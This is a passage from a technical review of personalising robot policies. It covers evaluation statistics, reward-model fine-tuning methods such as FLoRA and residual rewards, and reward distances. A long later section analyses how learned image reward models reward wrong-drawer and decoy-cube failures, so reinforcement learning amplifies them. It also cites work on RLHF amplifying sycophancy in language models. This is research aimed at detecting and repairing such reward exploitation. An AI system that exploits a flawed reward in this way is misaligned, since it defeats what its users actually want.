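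They also tested pairs of conflicting preferences. They scored each attempt on whichever preference it met better, and still gave no credit for failed tasks. Success was 66% and satisfaction 47.75%, compared with 73% and 63.4% in the matching tests without a conflict. Satisfaction among successful attempts therefore fell from 87% to 72%. Even under this generous scoring rule, when the robot completed the task, it followed its better preference less fully than it would have followed one alone.

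Neither test examines whether a robot notices the conflict or knows when to ask the user, which may be the most useful response.

### Limits of the benchmark

LIBERO-PeRM runs only in simulation, so it provides no evidence about worn grippers or slippery mugs. It includes only preferences that someone can put into words and software can score. This excludes, for example, a patient who can't describe the right pressure but can recognise it by feel.

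No one used the robots over time, so the benchmark can't show whether a policy keeps up as a person's wishes change or whether the person is happy with the result. Li and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how plausible the preferences were in a household, and the average was 8.35 out of 10, which they describe as initial validation. These ratings support the choice of preferences but not the satisfaction scores, because the participants did not judge the policies' attempts.

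### How many attempts are enough

A fall from 98% to 90% sounds substantial. With 50 attempts per policy, it is the difference between 49 successes and 45. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with n attempts each is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

This gives 8 ± 9 points. The true change could be a fall of 17 points or a gain of one.

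To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs the following number of attempts per policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.85 × 0.1096 / 0.0064 ≈ 135

With 50 attempts per policy, the chance is only about 40%. Differences between mid-range success rates take more attempts to detect. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 attempts per policy. Its formula is slightly different and would give 138 for the block-pusher.

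Robot experiments typically use 10 to 20 attempts, according to *PhAIL* (2026). *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 per task to measure differences below 10 points. The Toyota team ran 50 attempts on real robots and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition, and warned of a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring noise.

Published average success rates often don't show whether one policy is better than another. Jiang and colleagues found that only 19.8% of claims to a new best result on LIBERO were provably significant from the scores in the papers. A report should at least give the number of attempts along with the percentage, as *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends. In its example, one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. Their success rates differ by almost 19 percentage points, but the estimated probability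 that the second policy is better is still 11%.

Simple intervals work badly near 100%, where good policies tend to be. For 49 successes in 50, the simple interval runs from 94% to an impossible 102%. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its success rates, avoids this:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a policy succeeds in 49 of 50 attempts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is 89.5% to 99.6%. Two policies with this score could therefore differ by several points in their true success rates, so equal scores do not prove that fine-tuning did no harm. Even 10 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

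Starting both policies from the same positions can reduce the number of attempts needed to compare them. The comparison then depends on the starts where one policy succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the original policy fails from one of 50 starts, and the fine-tuned policy fails from that one and four others. If the policies were equally good and their results differed from four starts, the same policy would still succeed from all four one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that the original is better.

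The more the two policies' failures overlap, the more pairing reduces the number of attempts needed. Under the standard formula for paired attempts, which *PhAIL* also uses, detecting the fall in success rate from 98% to 90% takes about 96 pairs if the fine-tuned policy fails wherever the original does. If their failures are unrelated, it takes about 140 pairs, which is no fewer attempts than without pairing.

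Evaluators can also save effort by stopping early when the answer is clear. However, someone who applies an ordinary test after every few attempts and stops at the first significant result will too often find differences that don't exist. Sequential tests correct for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for comparing success rates, but it had little power to detect gaps below 20 points when few attempts were allowed, so it would probably miss the block-pusher's fall. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial credit and to continuous measures such as smoothness, and reports savings of up to 70% compared with a fixed number of attempts. Support for partial credit is useful for measuring preferences because labels such as 1/4 and 3/4 carry more information than yes or no.

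None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. Both the Toyota team and Li and colleagues tested fixed policies, and fine-tuning again with a different random seed could produce a better or worse policy. Showing that a method preserves competence takes several training runs, and *Continual World* typically used 20. An owner who only wants to know whether one robot still works can test that robot's policy alone.

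## Learning a reward for the preference without erasing the task

Some robots learned their task from human comparisons, so they already have a reward model that scores how well they do it. The easiest way to personalise such a robot would be to train that reward model a little further on a few hundred comparisons about style, then use it to train a policy. But the further training can make the reward model score the task less accurately, before the policy has changed at all. Chen and colleagues did not have this problem with their block-pusher, because they learned a separate reward for the preference alone.

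### How comparisons about style can erase a task

Suppose a reward has two parts: 5 points for closing a drawer and w points for working from the right, with w starting at zero. The user compares closing the drawer from the right with closing it from the left. Both options earn the 5 points, which cancel in the comparison, so training raises only w. If 10% of the user's answers are mistakes, w settles at ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives closing from the right a 90% chance of being preferred. Closing the drawer from the right now earns 7.2 points, closing it from the left earns 5, and pushing the table from the right earns 2.2, so a policy trained on this reward still closes the drawer.

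In a neural network, the same weights help score both the drawer and the position of the hand, and 200 comparisons are far too few to determine a layer of 65,536 weights. Many different reward functions therefore fit the user's answers equally well, including some that no longer score a closed drawer much higher than an open one.

Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. In their drawer example, they detected it by mapping the reward over situations sampled from the original policy. They use the robot that pushes the table from the right only to illustrate where such a reward could lead, and they did not count how often it happened.

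### How FLoRA works

FLoRA, their remedy, applies LoRA to the reward model rather than to the policy. It has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the task. Theirs had three hidden layers of 256 units and learned from 5,000 comparisons for closing a drawer and 20,000 for pressing a button.
2. Freeze its weights and add a low-rank correction to each hidden layer. The layer's output becomes Wx + (α/r)BAx, where x is the input, r is the rank and α sets the strength of the correction. Both r and α were 16, so the factor in front was 1.
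3. Fill B with zeros, as usual with LoRA, and A with random numbers. If A were also zero, neither matrix would ever change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.
4. Let the policy practise. At intervals, show the user pairs of segments from its attempts and use the answers to update A and B with the Bradley–Terry loss.
5. Between these updates, improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the adapted reward.

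The matrix A reduces a layer's 256 inputs to 16 numbers, and the correction depends only on those numbers. This limits how many different patterns the correction can respond to, which makes it harder to fit 200 answers arbitrarily. It does not limit the correction's size or confine it to the right-hand side of the drawer. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) notes that researchers have observed forgetting with LoRA in language models too.

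Marta and colleagues found that increasing the strength α gave a simulated running robot more of the desired style but less reward on the original task. The rank mattered less, and the robot showed the style at every rank they tried from 2 to 32. Changing α after training has no effect on the policy, which would need more training on the new reward.

### What the simulations found

The main robot-arm tests used three simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark: closing a drawer, pressing a button, and pressing a button behind a wall. The preference was to keep the arm out of the left side of the workspace. A program simulated the user and gave the wrong answer about 10% of the time. Each result is an average over five training runs.

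FLoRA had three competitors:

- Full fine-tuning trains every weight of the reward model on the new comparisons alone.
- Co-training also uses the old comparisons from which the reward model learned the task.
- SURF, a method from *SURF* (2022), stretches the new comparisons. The reward model labels extra pairs by itself when it is very confident of the answer (99% in these tests), and cropping the labelled segments in different places yields further examples.

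The first number in the table is the return on the original task, meaning the total reward over an attempt. The second is the return for style, which is zero if the arm never enters the left side and falls as it goes further in. Higher is better for both.

| Task and number of comparisons | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 200 | 3576 / −94 | 3506 / −126 | 2432 / −29 | 2971 / −18 |
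| Drawer, 400 | 4622 / −3.9 | 4203 / −1.0 | 3663 / −3.0 | 3412 / −10.7 |
| Button, 200 | 1044 / −13 | 738 / −21 | 1035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Button, 400 | 1825 / −4.4 | 1941 / −13.4 | 1638 / −11.9 | 1290 / −7.4 |
| Button behind wall, 200 | 1134 / −14 | 1258 / −16 | 952 / −6.6 | 393 / −18 |
| Button behind wall, 400 | 1645 / −13.4 | 1585 / −8.7 | 1392 / −6.1 | 727 / −4.9 |

FLoRA kept more of the original task performance than full fine-tuning in all six rows, and in all six settings with simulated walking and running robots. That consistency is better evidence than any single gap, because results varied a lot between runs. With 200 comparisons on the drawer, the task returns were 3576 ± 927 for FLoRA and 2971 ± 854 for full fine-tuning, and five runs are too few to establish that difference.

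The gap in style on the same row is clearer and favours full fine-tuning, which scored −18 ± 15 against FLoRA's −94 ± 41. If an attempt lasts 500 steps and positions are in metres, the FLoRA arm averaged about 19 cm into the left side and the fine-tuned arm about 4 cm. FLoRA had barely learned the preference. With 400 comparisons, it beat full fine-tuning on both task and style for the drawer, but for the button behind the wall it still did better on the task and worse on style.

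FLoRA's advantage over the other two methods is smaller. On the button with 200 comparisons, co-training nearly matched FLoRA's task return (1035 against 1044) and had a better style score. SURF had a higher task return than FLoRA in two of the six rows. Co-training's weakest result was on the drawer with 200 comparisons, where it retained the least task performance of any method. This is puzzling because it was the only method that still trained on the old data. Its return there was 2432 ± 1012, so one or two bad runs may explain the result.

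According to the paper's appendix, the program that played the user in these tests judged each segment by the sum of the task reward and the style reward. That would explain why 200 extra comparisons raised full fine-tuning's result on the button task from 210 to 1290. If the comparisons had concerned only the side of the workspace, adding more probably would not have restored task performance. A user who ignored whether the drawer closed might therefore cause more forgetting than the table shows.

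Returns are also a poor measure of success. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) includes the formula for Meta-World's button-pressing reward, which gives up to 10 points a step. Under that formula, a robot that held its hand at the button without pressing it could receive nearly 3 points a step, or almost 1,500 over a 500-step attempt. All four returns with 200 comparisons are lower than that. Marta and colleagues plot success rates separately and describe FLoRA's as high in every environment. But their table has no entry for a policy trained on the unmodified reward, so it shows how the methods rank but not how much each one lost.

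These experiments carried over only the reward model and trained every policy from scratch. The results therefore cover forgetting in the reward model, but not what happens to a trained policy when it continues learning on the adapted reward.

### The test on a real arm

For a test on a Franka arm, the preference was to close the drawer slowly. The reward model and the policy learned in simulation, with 200 comparisons, and the researchers then ran the policy on the real arm without further training. Marta and colleagues report averages over six attempts per method:

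| Method | Distance the drawer moved | Speed of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 2.58 cm | 0.018 m/s |
| SURF | 1.40 cm | 0.029 m/s |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 cm | 0.023 m/s |

FLoRA did best on both measures, and full fine-tuning moved the drawer by half a millimetre, but no method closed it. Marta and colleagues blame the drawer's spring, which behaved differently from the simulated one. The failures are therefore hard to attribute to forgetting, especially since they report no attempts with a policy trained on the original reward, which might also have failed against that spring. Each method failed all six attempts, so by the Wilson interval its true success rate could still be as high as 39%.

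A four-legged robot also learned to follow a person from one particular side, using 100 comparisons. In 20 test attempts, full fine-tuning succeeded 10% of the time, FLoRA 65% and SURF 75%. However, the robot came close to a collision in 40% of attempts with SURF and 10% with FLoRA, so SURF's higher success rate did not mean that it had preserved more of the original behaviour.

### Measuring how far a reward has moved

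A reward model can also be compared directly with its earlier version, without training a policy, but two rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. For example, the best policy stays the same if every reward is doubled, or if the robot gains extra reward for each centimetre it moves towards the handle and loses the same amount for each centimetre it moves away. The second change is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, Φ is any score for a situation, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long attempt, the discounted terms add up to an amount that depends only on the starting position.

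The EPIC distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced, ignores all such differences. Its first stage rewrites each reward R in a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises Φ(s), it lowers R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and because the formula subtracts one from the other, the change cancels. The other terms do the same for Φ(s′) and for a constant added to every reward. The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

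distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 between equivalent rewards, about 0.71 between unrelated ones and 1 between opposite ones. For the drawer, the table lists the distances Marta and colleagues measured from the original reward, the correlations those distances imply, and the returns from the 200-comparison row.

| Method | EPIC distance | Implied correlation | Task return | Style return |
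|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 0.216 | 0.91 | 3576 | −94 |
| SURF | 0.257 | 0.87 | 3506 | −126 |
| Co-training | 0.311 | 0.81 | 2432 | −29 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.327 | 0.79 | 2971 | −18 |

The ranking shows that FLoRA retains more of the original reward, as Marta and colleagues conclude. But a reward model that had learned nothing from the user would get a perfect score of 0, and the two methods closest to the original also learned the least about style. A fairer target would be the sum of the task and style rewards, which was available because the simulated user judged by it.

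Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much return a robot can lose by optimizing the wrong one. Under the true reward R, a policy that is optimal for the other reward earns at most 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ) less than the best policy, where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward and K measures how much more often the two policies make certain moves than the sample does. But the same assumptions imply that no policy's return can exceed K‖R‖/(1 − γ) in size, so the gap can never be larger than twice that. The theorem therefore adds nothing when the distance is above 1/8, as all four distances in the table are.

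Another criticism, from *STARC* (2023), is that the guarantee limits the absolute loss, whereas a user would want to know the loss relative to what the robot could have earned. A large EPIC distance doesn't prove harm either, since EPIC gives no lower limit on the loss.

The distance also depends on which steps the sample contains. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Measured on steps from a policy moving at random, this reward's distance from the true one was only 0.017. Adding steps from an expert raised the distance to 0.397. A policy trained on this reward had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The same problem could arise with the drawer. If the sample comes from the original policy, which has no reason to push the table, a high reward for pushing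 it would hardly affect the distance. Sampling more widely also has a drawback, because a learned reward can be inaccurate for situations outside its training data, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out.

### Adding a separate reward

Another way to protect the task is to leave its reward alone and learn a correction in a separate network. Cao and colleagues call this a residual reward model:

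r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The prior reward r₀ stays fixed, and only the residual r′, which takes the prior's score as an extra input, is trained on comparisons. Cao and colleagues derive the method by assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around r₀. The most probable reward then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the square of r′. In practice they replace the penalty with a hard limit that keeps r′ between −1 and 1.

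For personalisation, r₀ would be the task reward and r′ the learned style reward. The limit on r′ could then protect the task in a way that LoRA can't. If r₀ gives 5 more points per step for a closed drawer than for an open one, r′ can offset at most 2 of those points, however the user answers.

Cao and colleagues instead aimed to correct priors that might be wrong, so they scaled large priors down to a size the residual could overcome. Even with a sign-reversed prior that rewarded moving away from the button, the robot learned to press it in 100% of attempts. This is useful when the prior is unreliable, but the residual can also override a good task reward. A tighter limit on r′ would better protect a task reward that is trusted, but it could leave too little room for the preference.

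In the same paper, Cao and colleagues propose a reason why fine-tuning a reward model can stall. They trained a reward model on 50 demonstrations of pressing a button and then fine-tuned it on comparisons. Success levelled off at 20%, but reached 100% when they instead kept the same reward fixed and added a residual. Learning from demonstrations had minimised a squared error, while learning from comparisons minimised the Bradley–Terry loss, whose gradients have a different size and direction. Right after the switch, the reward model's gradient fell almost to zero and the model stopped changing. The change of loss may not be the whole cause, because the gradient would also fall almost to zero if the network's output had already reached the end of its range.

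The stall, in which the reward model changes too little to learn from the user, is a different problem from catastrophic reward forgetting, in which it changes so much that it loses the task. The explanation also doesn't apply to the drawer, because Marta and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss both before and during fine-tuning.

In experiments by Cao and colleagues, residual rewards performed well even when some of the simulated user's answers were wrong. With mistakes in 10% of comparisons, a robot with a simple hand-written prior pressed a button in 98.8% of attempts, against 16.0% for a method with no prior. With mistakes in 15%, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%. On a real Franka arm, policies trained in simulation with a prior picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts, while those trained without one never succeeded. Each figure averages five training runs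 with 20 attempts each. These tests show that a prior speeds up learning, but because all the comparisons described the task itself, they don't show that a residual can add a user's style while preserving a skill.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what remains from the original training. Co-training requires storing the old comparisons, which may number in the thousands. It followed the preference more closely than FLoRA in five of the six Meta-World settings but kept less of the task in all six. FLoRA needs only the trained reward network. A residual needs only the task reward's scores, not its weights, so the task reward can be a few lines of code or a detector that checks whether the drawer is shut. Neither Marta and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues compare a low-rank correction with a residual, so there is no direct evidence about which preserves a task better.

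Some of the methods also work together. When Marta and colleagues combined FLoRA with SURF, the task return was higher than with SURF alone in all 12 simulated settings, and the style return was higher in 11.

Someone first has to supply a task reward for a policy trained by imitation. Cao and colleagues tried writing it by hand, learning it from demonstrations and asking GPT-5, a language model, to write the code. GPT-5's reward gave the best results on Meta-World but went wrong for a simulated walker. It added points for speed, upright posture and height, which let the walker collect half the available reward by standing still. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by speed, so standing still earns much less.

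With any of these methods, it can also help to include some pairs that compare a successful attempt with a failed one. If the user judges the whole attempt rather than only its style, the reward model can learn from the answers that the drawer has to close.

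## Testing a learned reward before training on it

The flaw in the reward model that gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer could be found before training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion policies against this model and others that score camera images of a robot. They checked what happened in each attempt using object positions from the simulator, which the reward models did not receive. Their rewards describe the task, not a user's preference, but the test they propose needs only attempts by the original policy, so it could also help find a bad preference reward before training on it.

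### Reward models that judge images

Luo and colleagues mainly used a general-purpose reward model, which scores an attempt from images and the instruction and doesn't have to be trained anew for each task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built one such model, *Robometer*, from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. It estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete. It also predicts which of two videos shows the task done better, which let them train it on failed attempts that had no progress labels. On a real arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer's scores raised the success rate of π0, an older VLA from Physical Intelligence, from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes.

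Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) present the other main reward model in *RoboReward*. It scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. In three simulated tasks, more accurate versions of the reward model led to higher success after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that accuracy on stored attempts is a good guide to how well training will go.

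Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, and training then reinforced the mistake. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer makes the same kind of error.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The original policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%.

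The table shows how these rates changed after reinforcement learning. The last row is a control in which the reward was the true opening of the middle drawer, taken from the simulator.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer, with Liang and colleagues' own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
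| True completion | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policy, the task and the amount of training were the same in every row, so the learned rewards caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. These failures increased more in each of the five Robometer runs than in any of the five completion runs, and three further runs of each kind showed the same pattern.

The rise in success also makes Robometer look better than it was. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those points came from attempts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. With the completion reward, 10.8 of the 14.5 points came from attempts in which the robot did not open the upper drawer.

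Liang and colleagues' recipe penalizes the robot for every step and ends the attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of the failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer, but in only 73% of successes. It also exceeded 0.6 sooner in those failures, so the robot would incur fewer step penalties by opening the wrong drawer.

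Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They tested three policies for each reward, with 40 attempts per policy.

| Policy | Attempts | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

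The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The evidence that training on Robometer improved success is weaker, because the interval for the gain over the original policy includes zero.

### Why the usual checks pass

People usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if success rises during training. Success did rise here, but Robometer barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the original policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but 0.539 when the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures.

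The overall figure hides this because most failures were of another kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise. Robometer's AUROC against those was 0.914, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

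To find the source of the error, Luo and colleagues rescored stored images with different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", the average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01. Under "open the top drawer", the same attempts averaged 0.75, although they should have scored lower than attempts that had opened the top drawer, which averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names.

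This happened even though both reward models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Liang and colleagues drew their mismatched pairs from the whole collection, so in many of them the video and instruction probably differed in much more than the choice of drawer. Lee and colleagues reserved the lowest score for attempts with no relevant action, such as handling a completely different object. RoboReward still gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

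### Which outcomes become more common

The reweighting formula for training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β) and rescales, also explains why both outcomes grew. For a class of attempts, such as wrong-drawer failures, it gives:

new share = original share × [average of exp(reward/β) in the class] / [average of exp(reward/β) over all attempts]

Under weak optimisation, β is large and reward/β is small, so exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β. Substituting this and dropping the smaller terms leaves:

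new share ≈ original share × [1 + (mean reward of the class − mean reward of all attempts)/β]

A class of attempts therefore becomes more common when its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it scores lower than the successes. The table applies the approximation to the drawer task with 1/β = 0.5. The mean score for other failures can be calculated from the rest of the figures.

| Outcome | Original share | Mean Robometer score | Difference from overall mean | New share |
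|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-drawer failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 64.0% |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.32 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the original attempts were low-scoring failures, which pulled the overall mean down to 0.32. Training replaced some of them with successes and others with wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues observed this directly in a second set of runs, which began from a different policy, by comparing attempts from the same starting positions before and after training. In these runs, 302 failures other than wrong-drawer ones became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Changes between successes and wrong-drawer failures nearly cancelled out, with 45 attempts changing in one direction and 50 in the other.

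The effect of a reward therefore also depends on the policy, and a reward that harms a weak policy can be nearly harmless for a competent one. Suppose the three mean scores stayed the same, but the original policy succeeded in 90% of attempts and failed in each of the two ways in 5%. The overall mean would be about 0.616, slightly above the 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, so weak optimisation would make those failures slightly rarer. The margin is very small, though, so an error in the scores could reverse the result.

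*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) earlier derived the same condition for language models, where the unwanted outcome is agreeing with a user's false belief. It also showed that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original share of the unwanted outcome.

### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues used a second task to test whether the rule could predict the result in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube, the target, on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The original policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, the alternative was stacking the target. They therefore compared the mean reward of decoy stacks with that of target stacks rather than with that of all attempts.

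Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions. When a decoy of nearly the same red was there, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted that training would make decoy stacks more frequent. It predicted no increase for the other two placements. The results are from three training runs per placement.

| Placement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before training | Decoy stacks after training |
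|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Success reached 88% and 84% in the two placements with no predicted increase. In the flagged placement, training on the simulator's true success signal removed the decoy stacks, so the policy was capable of learning the task there.

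These predictions required knowing what the policy does when it avoids the mistake. With the target second, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, above the mean of all attempts (0.34) but below the mean of target stacks (0.73), so comparing them with all attempts would have raised a false alarm. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes, so comparing them with successes alone would have missed the problem.

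Predicting the result of the placement with two decoy colours required even more knowledge of the policy. The policy made a single choice of position for both colours. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores, which moved that choice towards the target's position for the near-red decoy as well. If Luo and colleagues had applied the rule to each colour separately, they would have predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall with the near-red decoy.

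### When success falls as well

Averages matter less under strong optimisation. As β shrinks, exp(reward/β) gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring attempts, so training favours whichever outcome is most common among them. In the second set of drawer runs, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues saw the classic sign of overoptimisation in their runs with a frozen denoising network, where the selector chose from 24 fixed noise sequences. In one drawer run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

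The 20 frozen-network runs covered both tasks and two reward models, Robometer and LIV. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 runs, and success clearly fell in seven of those. LIV, which measures how well the final image matches the instruction, was a particularly poor guide to stacking. In four runs with a blue decoy, policies trained on true success learned the task while their LIV scores fell.

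Across the 26 frozen-denoiser settings where Luo and colleagues could apply the formula, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures. They set β to match the reward gain that each run had reached, so the correlation is good evidence for the formula, but the predictions were not made in advance. The formula was less accurate for the drawer policies whose whole denoising network could change. With Robometer as the reward, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, but they rose by an average of 10.2 over eight runs.

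### A check before training

From this rule, Luo and colleagues derive a check with four steps:

1. Run the original policy once from the starting positions that will later serve for evaluation.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

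The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A program can label the outcomes in simulation, and a person can label them on a real arm by watching the videos. In the original policy's 120 attempts on the Franka arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged a Robometer score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged Robometer there too.

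The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the whole denoising network, and they made seven of those predictions before training. This is encouraging, but the studies cover only two tasks and one kind of mistake. The check also relies on someone thinking of the mistake before labelling the attempts.

Rare mistakes are harder to test. The 120 real attempts included only ten wrong-drawer failures, which was enough because the gap in scores was large. If a mistake does not appear in 120 attempts, its true rate could still be about 2.5%, and there would be no examples of it to score.

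This is consistent with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and success after training. Success also rose when Luo and colleagues trained the whole denoising network on RoboReward. But accuracy averaged over all attempts does not show which failures training will also make more common.

### Repairing the reward

In simulation, Luo and colleagues corrected the reward without any labels. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, rendered the camera images again and gave them to Robometer. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked as if the robot had opened nothing. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

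Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking placement that the check had flagged, decoy stacks fell from 20% to 0% and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of 120 attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

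Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced the robot's successes from 88 in 512 attempts to 25. The original policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successful attempts.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can move objects back. It would also hide violations of some preferences. If a user wants the robot not to disturb the other cups on a table, the reset would put the cups back before the reward model could detect that they had moved.

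Labels can also be used to repair a learned reward. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts to predict success from the policy's own camera features, then multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's output. In the runs from the second starting policy, Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. With the classifier added, success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-drawer failures fell by 0.6. The classifier alone did just as well. Personalisation would still need a preference reward, because a success classifier contains no information about how the user wants the task done.

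### Checking a preference reward

None of these experiments involved a preference, so extending the check to preferences is an inference from the rule. Step 2 then needs another kind of failure, attempts that meet the preference but fail the task, such as those in which the block-pusher never touches the block. If their mean reward is higher than that of the attempts they compete with, training should make them more common.

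A reward for the preference alone will almost always fail this check, because it gives such attempts the maximum score. A second check compares the mean reward of successful attempts with the mean of all attempts. If the successful attempts have the lower mean, weak optimisation will reduce the success rate. In the four-outcome example, where meeting the preference earned one point, successful attempts averaged 0.11 and all attempts averaged 0.15, so the second check correctly predicts the fall in success found by the full calculation.

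Adding a point for completing the task raises the average reward to 1.11 for successful attempts and 1.05 for all attempts, so training should increase the success rate. Attempts that meet the preference but fail the task still earn 1 point, which is now just below the overall average. If the original policy succeeded in 80% of attempts instead of 90% and still met the preference in 15%, the overall average would be 0.95, and these failures would be above it. Giving the preference point only when the task succeeds would reduce their reward to zero. LIBERO-PeRM's satisfaction score uses the same principle, but applying it during training requires a reliable way to detect success.

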